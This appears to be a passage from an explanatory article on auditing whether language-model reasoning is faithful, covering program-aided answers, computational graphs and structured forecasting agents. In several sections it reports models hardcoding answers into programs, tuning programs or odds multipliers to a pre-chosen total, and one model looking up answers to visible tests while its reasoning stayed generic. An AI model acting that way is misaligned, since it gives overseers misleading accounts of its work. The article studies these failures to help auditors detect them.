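| Three in ten such projects ship, not six | 40% | −0.61 | −1.25 | −1.25 |
| Total error | | | 1.15 | 0.82 |

The extracted model correctly predicts the direction of every change. Its total error is 1.15, compared with 1.89 for predicting no change, so it scores 1 − 1.15 / 1.89, or 0.39. Measured against the message-only program, it scores about −0.4, which means the translator's guesses predicted the language model's answers better than the language model's own stated ratios did. The factors in the rationale do matter, but the rationale overstates their effect, since the answers moved only about half to three quarters as far as it implies.

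The same scores don't work for omitted facts, because a program with no variable for a fact makes the same prediction as the no-change baseline. For these facts, the relevant measure is the size of the observed change. Suppose the user's message also said "I expect a delay", which the rationale never mentions. If deleting the remark raises the answer from 55% to 64%, the log-odds rise by 0.37. That is close to the effect of the departure, which the rationale presents as a main reason. Changing the project's name should have almost no effect, so it can be used to check for noise.

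Even a perfect program would make some errors, because the language model's answers vary. Mayne and colleagues estimated this limit by repeatedly questioning Qwen3-32B. An observer who always predicted its most common answer would have reached a normalised gain of 78%, compared with the 36% that real observers achieved. In the project example, averaging 20 replies with a standard deviation of 8 points gives each change in log-odds a standard error of about 0.1. This is small compared with 0.37 but as large as some of the differences between the two programs' errors. Three changes to one case are also too few to rank the programs reliably, so the auditor should compare their total errors over many rationales.

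## Letting the program produce the answer

So far, a program has checked an answer that the language model had already given. The language model can instead write only the program, and a computer runs it to produce the answer the user sees. For the software project, the language model would write something like the ten-line program shown earlier, and the user would see 69%, without a separate, conflicting estimate of 55%.

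### What the guarantee covers

*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) proposed letting the program produce the answer as a way to guarantee faithful explanations. First, a language model splits the question into smaller ones, written as comments, and writes code to answer them. Then a *deterministic solver*, which always returns the same output for the same code, runs it. Two other groups developed similar methods at about the same time, mainly to raise accuracy.

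The solver depends on the task. In one story, Gabrielle drives her daughter Dorothy to hospital, and Dorothy's son Vincent arrives later. The task is to work out how Vincent is related to Gabrielle. The language model writes down the two relationships, and the solver applies the rule that a daughter's son is a grandson.

The guarantee covers the step from program to answer. The code fully explains how the solver got its result, and anyone who edits the code and reruns it will get the answer the edit implies. The tool test by Somov and colleagues relied on the same principle. The guarantee does not cover how the language model came to write the code, which Lyu and colleagues call "still opaque". The model may have worked forwards from the question, or it may have started with an answer and written code that leads to it.

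Another of their examples is the question of whether a pear would sink in water. The language model supplies the densities of a pear and water from memory, and the program compares them. If the model had already concluded that pears float, it could supply any density for the pear below that of water, and the program would still compare the two numbers correctly. The program makes the comparison reliable, but the answer depends almost entirely on the density the model supplies for the pear.

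The guarantee also does not cover the program's comments. In the main experiments, nothing forced the comments to agree with the code, and removing them made little difference to accuracy on three of the four tasks examined. A user who cannot read code therefore relies on comments that may not describe what the program does.

The guarantee doesn't make the answer correct, either. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an interpreter runs a wrong program just as it runs a right one, so mistakes in turning the problem into code go unnoticed. Lyu and colleagues asked people to check reasoning that had led to right answers. The raters found more than 90% of it fully correct for arithmetic problems, but only 67% for yes-or-no general knowledge questions. In one case, the system correctly answered that Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, but it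 used the false premise that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India.

The table shows the accuracy of Codex with an ordinary chain of thought and with a program.

| Task | Chain of thought | Program and solver |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K) | 63.3% | 72.3% |
| Working out dates | 59.9% | 81.6% |
| Family relationships | 48.5% | 58.9% |
| General knowledge, yes or no | 72.5% | 63.0% |

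Programs helped on problems that were difficult to calculate but hurt on those that mostly required recalling facts. When Codex had to state the result of its own code without a solver, its accuracy on the arithmetic problems fell by 51 points. It solved only 20% of these problems when it answered without any written reasoning, so it probably didn't know most of the answers beforehand and is unlikely to have written its programs to fit them. This argument is much weaker for current reasoning models, which can write thousands of words of reasoning before any code.

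### Traces that nobody runs

Many questions involve steps that are hard to program, such as deciding which sport a phrase refers to. *Watch Your Steps* (Cohen and Cohen, 2024) introduced *Program Trace Prompting* for such cases. The prompt describes the functions of a Python program and shows records of what they returned for a few examples, but contains no working code. The language model then writes a similar record for a new question without running any code.

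One question is whether the soccer player Santi Cazorla could plausibly have scored a touchdown. The trace calls `sport_for('Santi Cazorla')`, which returns "soccer", and `sport_for('scored a touchdown.')`, which returns "NFL football and rugby". It then calls `consistent_sports`, which compares the two results and returns false. Across 23 varied tasks, this format was about as accurate as an ordinary chain of thought (86.4% against 85.5%).

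Because no interpreter runs the trace, the language model can break the rules that the format suggests. In one faulty trace, the first function returned "soccer", but the comparison used "rugby" and came out true. Real Python code would have used "soccer" in the comparison. Errors in choosing or connecting the steps accounted for 22% of the wrong traces, and wrong results within a step accounted for the rest.

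Cohen and Cohen also tested whether a step used only its declared inputs. They removed the first sport from the inputs of `consistent_sports`, which left the step with nothing to compare the second sport to. Accuracy did not fall, because the model could still read the missing sport elsewhere in the trace. When they ran the altered step alone, its result matched the one in the full trace only 57% of the time. Of 25 unaltered steps from language tasks, only three behaved significantly differently when restricted to their declared inputs.

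This test would be hard to apply to an ordinary chain of thought, which doesn't name its steps or their inputs. Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, trained models to write traces that name both, and built automatic checks that flag suspicious patterns of steps. These checks can find probable errors, but they offer no guarantee about where the answer came from.

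### Rewarding a model for agreeing with its own graph

Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, trained four models with two to four billion parameters to write computational graphs that a program can execute. Suppose Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May. The graph has the constants 48 and 2, a node that divides 48 by 2 to get 24, and a last node that adds 48 and 24 to get the total, 72.

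The models first learned to imitate reference graphs that GPT-4o had written for the arithmetic problems. The researchers required the last node of each reference graph to be an operation, because otherwise GPT-4o could have put the answer in a constant and surrounded it with irrelevant steps. This requirement didn't fully rule that out, since a last node that added 0 to 72 would still have met it. Reinforcement learning then rewarded validly formatted graphs that produced the right result and shared values with the reference graph.

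The table gives accuracy averaged over the four models. The first test set uses familiar word problems but redefines the arithmetic operators, so that "+" might mean "add, then subtract 2". On the last two sets, the model has to reproduce a whole proof.

| Test set | Prose, by imitation | Prose, with reinforcement learning | Graph, by imitation | Graph, with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
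| GSM8k+ (redefined arithmetic) | 24% | 8% | 33% | 35% |
| iGSM (generated word problems) | 49% | 32% | 47% | 59% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 40% | 61% | 14% | 19% |
| Entailment (science proofs) | 4% | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| ProofWriter (logic proofs) | 48% | 10% | 48% | 61% |

Models that wrote graphs did very badly on MATH. Senatorov and colleagues attribute this partly to memorisation. A test for leaked data suggested that the models had seen many of these problems before, which would favour answers in familiar prose. But models trained to give only an answer, with no reasoning, still did better than those that wrote graphs, scoring 26%. The graphs could use only addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, powers and remainders, which is a narrow set of operations for competition mathematics.

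#### Consistency or faithfulness

In a second set of experiments, the models wrote a graph and then stated an answer separately. Training gave them 3 points if the stated answer equalled the graph's result (a match, in the audit's terms), even if both were wrong, and deducted half a point if they differed. A further reward depended on whether the stated answer was right.

To find out whether the answers depended on the graphs, Senatorov and colleagues edited each graph and asked for the answer again, as Somov and colleagues had done with checklists. After reinforcement learning, the share of cases in which the answer agreed with the graph both before and after the edit rose from 21% to 40% on MATH, from 44% to 48% on iGSM and from 49% to 52% on ProofWriter. Senatorov and colleagues conclude that the training made the models rely more on their graphs.

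Their results for individual models on MATH suggest a different explanation:

| Agreement between answer and graph | Llama 3.2 3B, before and after reinforcement learning | Qwen3 4B, before and after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Original graph | 35% → 88% | 54% → 69% |
| Edited graph | 45% → 47% | 52% → 54% |
| Both | 18% → 42% | 30% → 38% |

Llama became far more consistent with its own graphs but followed edits barely more often than before. If it follows 47% of edits and agrees with 88% of its original graphs, and the two are independent, it will do both about 41% of the time, which accounts for nearly all of the 42%. The training therefore mostly taught the model to be consistent, which is what the reward measured. Somov and colleagues' training on fact-checking had the same effect.

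On the problems with redefined arithmetic, even consistency did not improve. Qwen3 4B's graphs gave the right result 44.3% of the time, but its stated answers were right only 0.2% of the time. However, 42.0% of the stated answers matched the solutions to the original problems. The researchers conclude that the model was repeating memorised answers instead of using its graph.

However, a model that worked through its own graph with ordinary arithmetic would also get the original answer whenever the graph was right, which was about 44% of the time. Such a model would be using the graph but misreading the plus sign. Checking whether the answers to edited graphs match ordinary arithmetic would distinguish between these explanations.

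Two other studies rewarded models for properties related to faithfulness, with similarly limited success. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026), models answering questions about images received credit only if the answer was right and the reasoning supported it. Their reasoning stayed consistent with their answers, but they settled on shortcuts such as following a correct caption in the prompt. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports a reward based on how much a model's behaviour changed when its reasoning was altered. This reward did not make the reasoning more faithful, possibly because a model can earn it by depending on the presence of a reasoning passage, regardless of its content.

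A developer can avoid this problem by discarding the separately stated answer and using only the graph's result, as Senatorov and colleagues did in their main experiments. The answer then has to follow from the graph, but the language model may still have chosen an answer first and written the graph to produce it.

### Solving the problem before writing the program

*Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) looked for evidence of this in the reasoning that models write before their programs. It tested three reasoning models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B, on 100 problems from each of four sets. The problems involved finding a time for a meeting, planning a day of meetings across a city, solving logic grid puzzles and rearranging stacks of blocks. Most of the prompts explicitly told the model to have the program solve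 the problem instead of solving it in prose.

Some programs were in Python, where the model has to write the search for a solution itself. Others were in a *declarative* language, where the model writes the constraints and a solver searches for a solution. For each problem, GPT-OSS and Qwen each wrote both kinds of program and DeepSeek wrote one kind, for a total of 2,000 attempts.

Amonkar and colleagues call reasoning *solver-like behaviour* when it assigns, tests or rules out values for the unknowns. "Each meeting needs a start time" only sets up the problem, while "Monday at 10 clashes with Ann's call, so try 11" starts to solve it. A language model labelled every paragraph, and its labels matched a person's on 103 of 110 paragraphs.

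Solver-like behaviour appeared in 85% of the reasoning traces and took up 24% of their tokens. In 77% of all traces, the model wrote out a complete answer before writing the program. It did more solver-like reasoning when writing Python than when writing in the declarative languages. On the city meetings, such reasoning made up about 38% of the reasoning before a Python program, compared with 18% to 19% before a declarative one.

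#### Programs that inherit an answer

Of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163 (9%) took at least part of their answer from the prose. Amonkar and colleagues distinguish three ways of doing this:

| Type of program | Number | Correct when the answer in the prose was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| *Hardcoded*: prints an answer without computing it | 47 | 0 of 19 |
| *Partly fixed*: computes an answer, but with some decisions from the prose written in | 88 | 1 of 13 |
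| *Steered*: searches, but in an order or with a preference that leads to the prose answer | 28 | 2 of 2 |
| *Independent*: searches under all the constraints | 1,628 | 27 of 84 |

Hardcoding was rare, and GPT-OSS wrote 40 of the 47 hardcoded programs, all in Python for the city meetings. But hardcoded programs are hard to detect from their output, because all 26 whose prose answer was correct passed the usual test of whether the output solves the problem. The solver's guarantee didn't apply to those answers, because the solver hadn't computed them.

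Independent programs also usually agreed with the prose, printing exactly the answer in the reasoning in 1,027 of the 1,174 cases (88%) where the two could be compared. Most of this agreement is unsurprising, because the prose answer was usually right and a sound program would find it too. But of the 84 independent programs written after a wrong prose answer, 37 printed the same wrong answer. The model may have misread the problem once and carried the misreading into both the prose and the program, or the labelling may have missed a subtle form of inheritance. Either way, a program that does its own search is not necessarily an independent check on the model that wrote it.

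Amonkar and colleagues could identify inherited answers because they had the full reasoning traces, which the companies behind the leading commercial models keep private. Even a full trace may not reveal the problem. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports that a small model trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks often wrote programs that used a table to look up the answers to the visible tests, while its chain of thought contained only generic remarks about debugging.

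#### Hiding the values

Warnings in the prompt reduced the solver-like share of the reasoning by only about a quarter, but they cut the number of hardcoded programs GPT-OSS wrote for the city meetings from 40 to 0 with one warning and to 1 with another. The number of partly hardcoded programs rose from 11 to 15 with the first warning and fell to 7 with the second, so some programs still visited people in an order the model had chosen in its prose.

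Removing the values from the problem worked much better. Amonkar and colleagues replaced the names, times, durations and places with placeholders such as `Person1` and `T1`, and gave the program the real values only when it ran. The model could still describe the problem's structure but had almost nothing to solve.

Solver-like text fell by 97%, from 2,820 tokens per problem to 78. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points, which could be due to chance. The largest gain was for GPT-OSS on the city meetings in Python, from 66% to 82%, partly because programs that had inherited wrong answers now had to compute the answers. Qwen's reasoning became 54% longer, and in the longest traces the extra text was about making the program handle values the model couldn't see.

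The researchers tested placeholders on only two models and two kinds of scheduling problem, where the values are easy to separate from the structure. Within those limits, the method clearly helps an auditor, because it prevents the model from hardcoding an answer and nobody has to read the reasoning to enforce this.

### A program written to give 55%

A program is easier to fit to a chosen answer when it is probabilistic, because many different likelihood ratios are reasonable readings of "a strong sign", whereas a schedule either satisfies its constraints or does not. To get a 55% chance of shipping, the language model can keep the ten-line program and raise the rate of good betas among slipping projects from 20% to 37%. The result isn't hardcoded. The program still conditions on both pieces of evidence and computes its result correctly, and the solver's guarantee applies in full.

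Rerunning the program with other inputs would expose a hardcoded 55% but not the fitted program. The hardcoded program would still return 55% with a base rate of three in ten. The fitted program would return 26%, which is a sensible response to the change, although the original ratios give 39%. To detect the fitting, the auditor would have to compare the 37% with any information about betas from the user or the rationale.

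An auditor can also measure how easily a program could be fitted to a chosen answer by asking for programs that reach different answers. Kim and colleagues did this with logic problems, telling models in one run to prove a conclusion and in another to refute it. If a model succeeds at both, at least one translation is wrong, unless the premises contradict each other. On one set of 203 problems, this happened for at most four once the researchers had removed those with faulty premises or labels. The verbal rationale about the project would probably fail such a test, because a translator could defend either the low ratio of 1.63 for the beta, which gives 55%, or a ratio of 5.3, which gives 80%.

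Placeholders prevent this kind of fitting when the user's message supplies the numbers. The auditor replaces "six in ten", "twice" and "three times" with names, and the language model writes:

```
odds = BASE / (1 - BASE)
odds = odds / DEPARTURE    # more common in projects that slip
odds = odds * BETA         # more common in projects that ship
return odds / (1 + odds)
```

With 0.6, 2 and 3 filled in at run time, the result is 69%. The model couldn't have tuned the program to return 55% because it wrote the program without access to these values. It could still have biased the result by leaving out the beta or by adding a rule that discounts betas after a departure, since the placeholders hide the values but not whether each fact raises or lowers the probability. The auditor therefore has to compare the program's structure with the message.

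When the rationale contains only words, there are no values to hide, and someone has to choose the ratios. If the model that writes the program also chooses the ratios, it can again fit them to an answer. Some forecasting systems avoid this by judging each piece of evidence separately and combining the judgments with a fixed calculation.

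## Forecasts computed from separately judged evidence

Computing a forecast with a program is harder than solving a word problem with one, because the inputs are judgements too. A word problem includes the numbers it needs, such as how many clips Natalia sold. For a forecast, the language model usually has to choose numbers that no source gives, such as how far a weak night on the futures market should lower the odds that Apple's shares close above $300.

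Most forecasting agents never write such a number down. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that they usually search the web, list points for and against, and attach a probability at the end. Cao, Du and colleagues asked three "deep research" agents, which make long searches and write reports, whether Apple would close above $300 on 19 May 2026 (it did not). The agents found much of the same evidence but gave probabilities of 75%, 45% and 43%. The one that answered 45% had first put the chance of a large enough rise on an ordinary day at 30–40%. It then mentioned momentum and market risks, called the question "essentially a coin toss" and settled on 45%, without any calculation connecting these steps.

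A model's written reasoning also doesn't reliably show which evidence affected its forecast. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports a test that removed news articles one at a time from a forecasting model's prompt. Removing an article moved the forecast by more than five percentage points in 460 cases, but in 107 of them (23%) the reasoning did not change.

### A base probability and a few multipliers

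Cao and colleagues' own system, AuditForecast, requires the agent to fill in a structured report in three stages:

1. *Base probability.* The agent chooses a quantitative model that suits the question, looks up the inputs and runs the model in code. If no such model exists, it estimates a starting probability from the current situation.
2. *Factors.* The agent looks for evidence that the base probability leaves out. It drops anything the base already includes (the scope check) and merges factors that share a cause (the independence check).
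3. *Multipliers.* The agent gives each factor an odds multiplier, which is its estimate of the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the base odds by all of these gives the forecast.

For the Apple question, the agent assumed that the price had no trend and that its daily changes had a standard deviation of 1.53%. From an overnight price of $296.71, the shares had to rise by 1.1%, or 0.72 standard deviations, which has a probability of 23.6%. The agent then applied three factors:

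| Step | Multiplier | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base probability | | 0.309 | 24% |
| Stock index futures fell overnight | 0.85 | 0.263 | 21% |
| Apple kept rising above $300 during the day and closing below it | 0.78 | 0.205 | 17% |
| Earnings were strong and Apple announced a $100 billion buyback | 1.12 | 0.229 | 19% |

A reader can challenge any line of this table. For example, the agent counted the futures separately because its base model assumes no trend. But the overnight price, taken an hour after the futures prices, was already $1.13 below the previous close, so it may have reflected the same bad news. Dropping the futures factor gives a forecast of 21%. Starting from the previous close instead and keeping all three factors gives 26%.

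### Results on live questions

Researchers usually grade probability forecasts by the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. On the Apple question, a forecast of 19% scores 0.04 and one of 75% scores 0.56. A single question proves little, since events with a 75% chance should fail to happen a quarter of the time.

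Cao and colleagues used questions that resolved in April and May 2026 and were still open when the agents answered, so no agent could have looked up the result. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini each answered 831 questions, which came from two markets where people bet on events, Polymarket (562) and Kalshi (220), and from the FutureX benchmark (49). Gemini 3 Flash answered 709 questions over a different period. The table compares AuditForecast with an agent that used the same model but reasoned in prose, and with the probability implied by the market price at the time.

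| Model and market | Prose agent | AuditForecast | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, Polymarket | 0.1342 | 0.1225 | 0.1494 |
| GPT-5.4, Kalshi | 0.1028 | 0.0870 | 0.1060 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Polymarket | 0.1387 | 0.1270 | 0.1494 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Kalshi | 0.1280 | 0.1074 | 0.1060 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Polymarket | 0.1603 | 0.1420 | 0.1617 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Kalshi | 0.1699 | 0.1284 | 0.1166 |

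AuditForecast did better than the prose agent in all six rows and better than the market in four. For GPT-5.4, it lowered the Brier score by 9% on Polymarket and 15% on Kalshi. The evidence is somewhat weaker than it would be from 831 independent questions, because many were about share prices in the same few weeks, when a single rally could determine the answers to dozens of them.

Much of the accuracy seems to come from the base probability. On 369 Polymarket questions about whether a value would pass a threshold, GPT-5.4's base probabilities alone scored 0.0980, and applying the multipliers improved the score only to 0.0938. In a test of 37 events, AuditForecast scored 0.0764, compared with 0.0815 when the agent weighed the factors in prose instead of multiplying. The difference favours multiplying, but 37 events are too few to establish that it is more accurate.

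### Checking the parts of a forecast

Because AuditForecast records each part separately, Cao and colleagues could examine the parts across many forecasts. In GPT-5.4's forecasts of share prices, 91.8% of the base probabilities came from the same type of model as in the Apple example. To estimate the size of daily price changes, some agents used past prices, some used option prices and some blended the two. This choice hardly matters in the Apple example, where past prices alone give 23% and option prices alone give 24%.

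To check the factors, a language model looked up what had happened between each forecast and its resolution. It judged that 73% of the multipliers pointed in the right direction and that 66% were a reasonable size. Far more multipliers were too strong than too weak. The agent also left out some evidence it had found. For example, news of an Iran ceasefire drove a broad rally on 22 April. The agent's search summaries often mentioned this news, but only about half of the forecasts for that day included it as a factor.

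These percentages are rough because the judge had access to each question's outcome, and a single outcome isn't enough to determine a likelihood ratio. A fall in futures can be a good reason to lower the odds even if Apple's shares then rise, but the judge would probably mark that multiplier as wrong. Comparing many days on which futures fell by a similar amount would be a fairer check, though it would test only whether the multipliers match the stock market's behavior, not whether they express the agent's reasons.

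### Judging one item at a time

*LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts from evidence an agent has already collected and keeps the judgements about it separate. It first sets a prior probability from past data if there are any. Otherwise, the language model estimates the prior without seeing the evidence, or the program treats all options as equally likely.

The language model then judges each item in a separate call containing only the question and that item. It labels how strongly the item supports or opposes each possible answer, and a fixed table converts the labels into likelihoods. On questions where several options can be true, for example, strong support means that the item had an 85% chance of appearing if the option is true and a 15% chance if it is false, a ratio of 5.7. The model also names the item's original source so the program can keep one item per source. LEAP can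 repeat each call several times and give less weight to items for which the replies differ.

Finally, a *closed-form* update (a formula that needs no further calls to the model) combines everything. The program measures the contribution of each item of evidence by removing it and recomputing the forecast. LEAP gave Georgia, the eventual winner, an 80% chance of winning the 2026 Rugby Europe Championship. Without the official tournament page, the forecast would have been 44%.

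Chen and colleagues compared LEAP with the same model reading the same evidence in one prompt. Only 157 of their 347 questions were forecasts. The rest were research questions, converted mostly to multiple choice. All five models were more accurate with LEAP, by 2 to 8 percentage points. The Brier score improved clearly for Grok 4.20 Fast (from 0.297 to 0.192) and GPT-5.4 mini (from 0.274 to 0.210), and slightly for Claude Haiku 4.5. It barely changed for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and got slightly worse for DeepSeek-V3.2 (from 0.231 to 0.237).

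In a closer study of 60 questions, LEAP scored 0.206 and the single prompt 0.269 (lower is better). Adding LEAP's prior to the single prompt improved its score only to 0.251, so the separate judgements also seem to help. But LEAP without its prior scored 0.281, worse than the single prompt.

One of Chen and colleagues' examples shows that LEAP can count the same evidence twice. LEAP forecast the highest price that Apple's shares would reach on 23 January 2026. Its prior came from the last seven daily highs and had a mean of $250.74 and a standard deviation of $7.52. One of the evidence items was the previous day's high, which must have been among those seven. LEAP looks for shared sources only among the evidence items, so it missed this overlap with the prior. The item's reported contribution was a shift of only 15 cents in the forecast's mean. The item also narrowed the standard deviation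 from about $6.40 to $5.70, which made the forecast more confident than the evidence justified. A reader who checked the contributions would not have noticed this, because they cover only shifts in the mean.

### What the model supplies and what the program computes

*BIRD* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) infers how much each factor counts from a language model's judgements, without ever asking the model directly. For a decision such as whether to build a charging station at a given site, the model lists relevant factors and then judges 128 random combinations of them in words such as "likely". The program turns the words into numbers and searches for the factor probabilities that best reproduce these judgements. For a particular site, the model identifies which factors apply and the program combines their odds.

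BIRD's probabilities agreed with human judgments of which of two facts better supported an outcome, or whether they were equally strong, much more often than chain-of-thought estimates did (F1 scores of 0.59 and about 0.30). BIRD was less impressive at choosing the right outcome, beating chain-of-thought prompting by about 1.5 points on each of three test sets with Llama 3.1 but losing on two of the three with Llama 2. The questions tested common sense, planning and the order of events, not forecasting.

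*Analytica* (Cheng, Richardson and Chin, 2026) uses a language model to split a claim into a tree of smaller claims. Other agents research the claims at the ends of the branches and score each from 0 to 1. Another model reads their scores and reports, then chooses weights, and the program computes the weighted sum. On 736 questions about financial and prediction markets, this raised the accuracy of a basic search agent from 53.9% to 65.6%. Accuracy was already 63.2% when the model wrote the combined score itself, so most of the gain came from splitting the claim.

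Cheng and colleagues also added errors to the scores at the ends of the branches. When the model wrote the combined score itself, these errors made little difference, because the model relied mainly on the text of the reports rather than the scores in the tree. The weighted sum does depend on those scores, but the model sees them before choosing the weights.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) has the language model update the probability itself. After each search, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster writes a new probability and a summary of the evidence for and against, and a program combines the final probabilities from several runs. One question was whether WorldAtlas.com would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, the estimate stayed at 65% for several steps, then dropped to 28% in the final answer, when the model concluded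 that the site's static maps would take years to update. This was a good judgement that the other four runs missed. The drop is equivalent to multiplying the odds by 0.21, though the model never wrote down a multiplier.

| System | Language model supplies | Program computes |
|---|---|---|
| AuditForecast | Type of base model, factors, multipliers | Base probability, product of the odds |
| LEAP | A label for each item, sometimes the prior | Likelihoods, final probabilities, contributions |
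| BIRD | Factors, verdicts on whole cases, which factors apply | Factor weights, final probability |
| Analytica | Smaller claims, their scores and weights | Weighted sum |
| Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster | A new probability after each search | Combination of several runs |

Murphy also tried replacing the model's updates with an explicit calculation on the same evidence. Gemini 3 Flash rated, from 0 to 10, how typical each search result would be if the answer were "yes" and if it were "no", and the program used the ratio of the two ratings as a likelihood ratio. On 80 questions, the best version of this calculation had a Brier score of 0.117, better than the starting probability alone (0.136) but clearly worse than the model's own updates (0.088). Asking directly for the logarithm of the ratio was worse still, because the replies were too extreme and often favored the wrong answer.

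So an explicit calculation does not always improve a forecast. The benefit probably depends on where the calculation starts and what method it replaces. Murphy's calculation started from a market price or 50%, while AuditForecast often starts from a good quantitative model. Murphy's calculation also replaced an agent that revised its estimate as it searched, while LEAP replaced a single reading of all the evidence.

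### Multipliers that reach a preferred total

Cao and colleagues call AuditForecast's reports auditable, and readers can check the sources, question a multiplier and redo the arithmetic. But a single agent sees all the evidence and writes the base probability, the multipliers and the total, so it could decide on the total first.

The Apple example leaves plenty of room for this. Multipliers of 0.95, 0.92 and 1.24 would give 25%, and multipliers of 0.70, 0.62 and 1.12 would give 13%. Each multiplier stays on the same side of 1 as before, and the agent could defend any of these values in a sentence. The agent has less freedom in setting the base probability here, because most of the inputs to that probability are published prices.

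Accuracy doesn't rule out this kind of fitting. An agent with web search might find the market's own probability and choose multipliers that lead close to it. Its forecasts would then be about as accurate as the market's, even though the listed factors had no influence on them. Consistency doesn't rule it out either. When Cao and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 five times on each of 50 questions, the forecasts had an average standard deviation of four points, and 86% of the recurring factors kept the same direction. This pattern would appear whether the agent weighed each factor separately or favoured the same total every time.

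An auditor can check whether the agent is adjusting its multipliers to reach a particular total by running it repeatedly with and without the evidence for one factor. Without Apple's failures to close above $300, the other two multipliers give 23% if unchanged. If the agent instead lowers the multiplier for the futures from 0.85 to 0.66 and still reports 19%, it is probably fitting the multipliers to that total.

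Judging each item in isolation, as LEAP does, prevents this kind of adjustment. A model that sees only one item cannot adjust its label to offset the others, and a fixed table of labels leaves little room for small changes. But the model still sees the question and may already favour an answer. If that preference raises each of five likelihood ratios by a factor of 1.2, the combined odds rise by a factor of about 2.5, which turns a 50% forecast into 71%. The agent that collected the evidence could also have favoured one side, because it saw what it had already found when deciding what to look for next. As with any computed answer, the calculation does not show why the model chose its labels.

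Judging each item in isolation also hides relations between items. In the software project, a model shown only the good beta would give it full weight, because it would have no information that the lead engineer who ran the beta had left. Murphy's results suggest that this matters. When the model rated raw search results without any earlier evidence, the forecasts were hardly better than the starting probability, but they improved when it was also given a summary of the earlier evidence. Murphy removed the current probability from that summary to keep it from influencing the ratings. This is a sensible compromise, although a model can still estimate that probability from the earlier evidence.

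### How overlapping evidence distorts the result

All of these products assume that the pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates the effect of dependence in artificial problems where each source issues three reports, each right 65% of the time. The table shows how many independent reports three agreeing ones are worth when their errors are correlated to different degrees, and the probability they would imply from a prior probability of 50%.

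| Correlation between reports | Worth in independent reports | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 (exact copies) | 1.00 | 65% |

Multiplying all three ratios gives 86% in every row, which is too high in all but the first. Counting the source once gives 65%, which is right only for exact copies.

Each forecasting system reduces double counting differently. AuditForecast merges factors with a common cause. In the test of 37 events, GPT-5.4 merged factors in 43% of cases. In those cases, the average number of factors fell from 2.6 to 1.1 and the Brier score fell from 0.104 to 0.088. But the agent itself judges whether factors overlap, and two stronger models still detected double counting in 6% and 9% of the test, compared with 13% without the check. LEAP keeps one item per source, which reduced its calibration error from 0.158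 to 0.088 in the study of 60 questions.

Murphy's calculation instead weakened all the evidence by raising each likelihood ratio to a power, which was 0.35 in the best-performing version. At that setting, three agreeing reports count as 1.05 reports, which is about right if they are copies, but a single independent report counts as only about a third of a report.

Counting each source once can also make a good model less accurate. Shao and colleagues told language models how strongly the reports were correlated, then instructed them to count only the earliest report from each source. When the reports' errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 problems, and their answers moved further from the correct probabilities, with the average squared error rising by 0.044. The same instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate when the reports were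 independent and more accurate when they were copies.

In real forecasts nobody knows how correlated the reports are, but an auditor can run the calculation twice, once with every report at full weight and once with one report per source. For three agreeing reports like those in the table, this gives a range of 65% to 86%. A forecast of 86% assumes the reports are independent, and the auditor should ask for evidence that they are.
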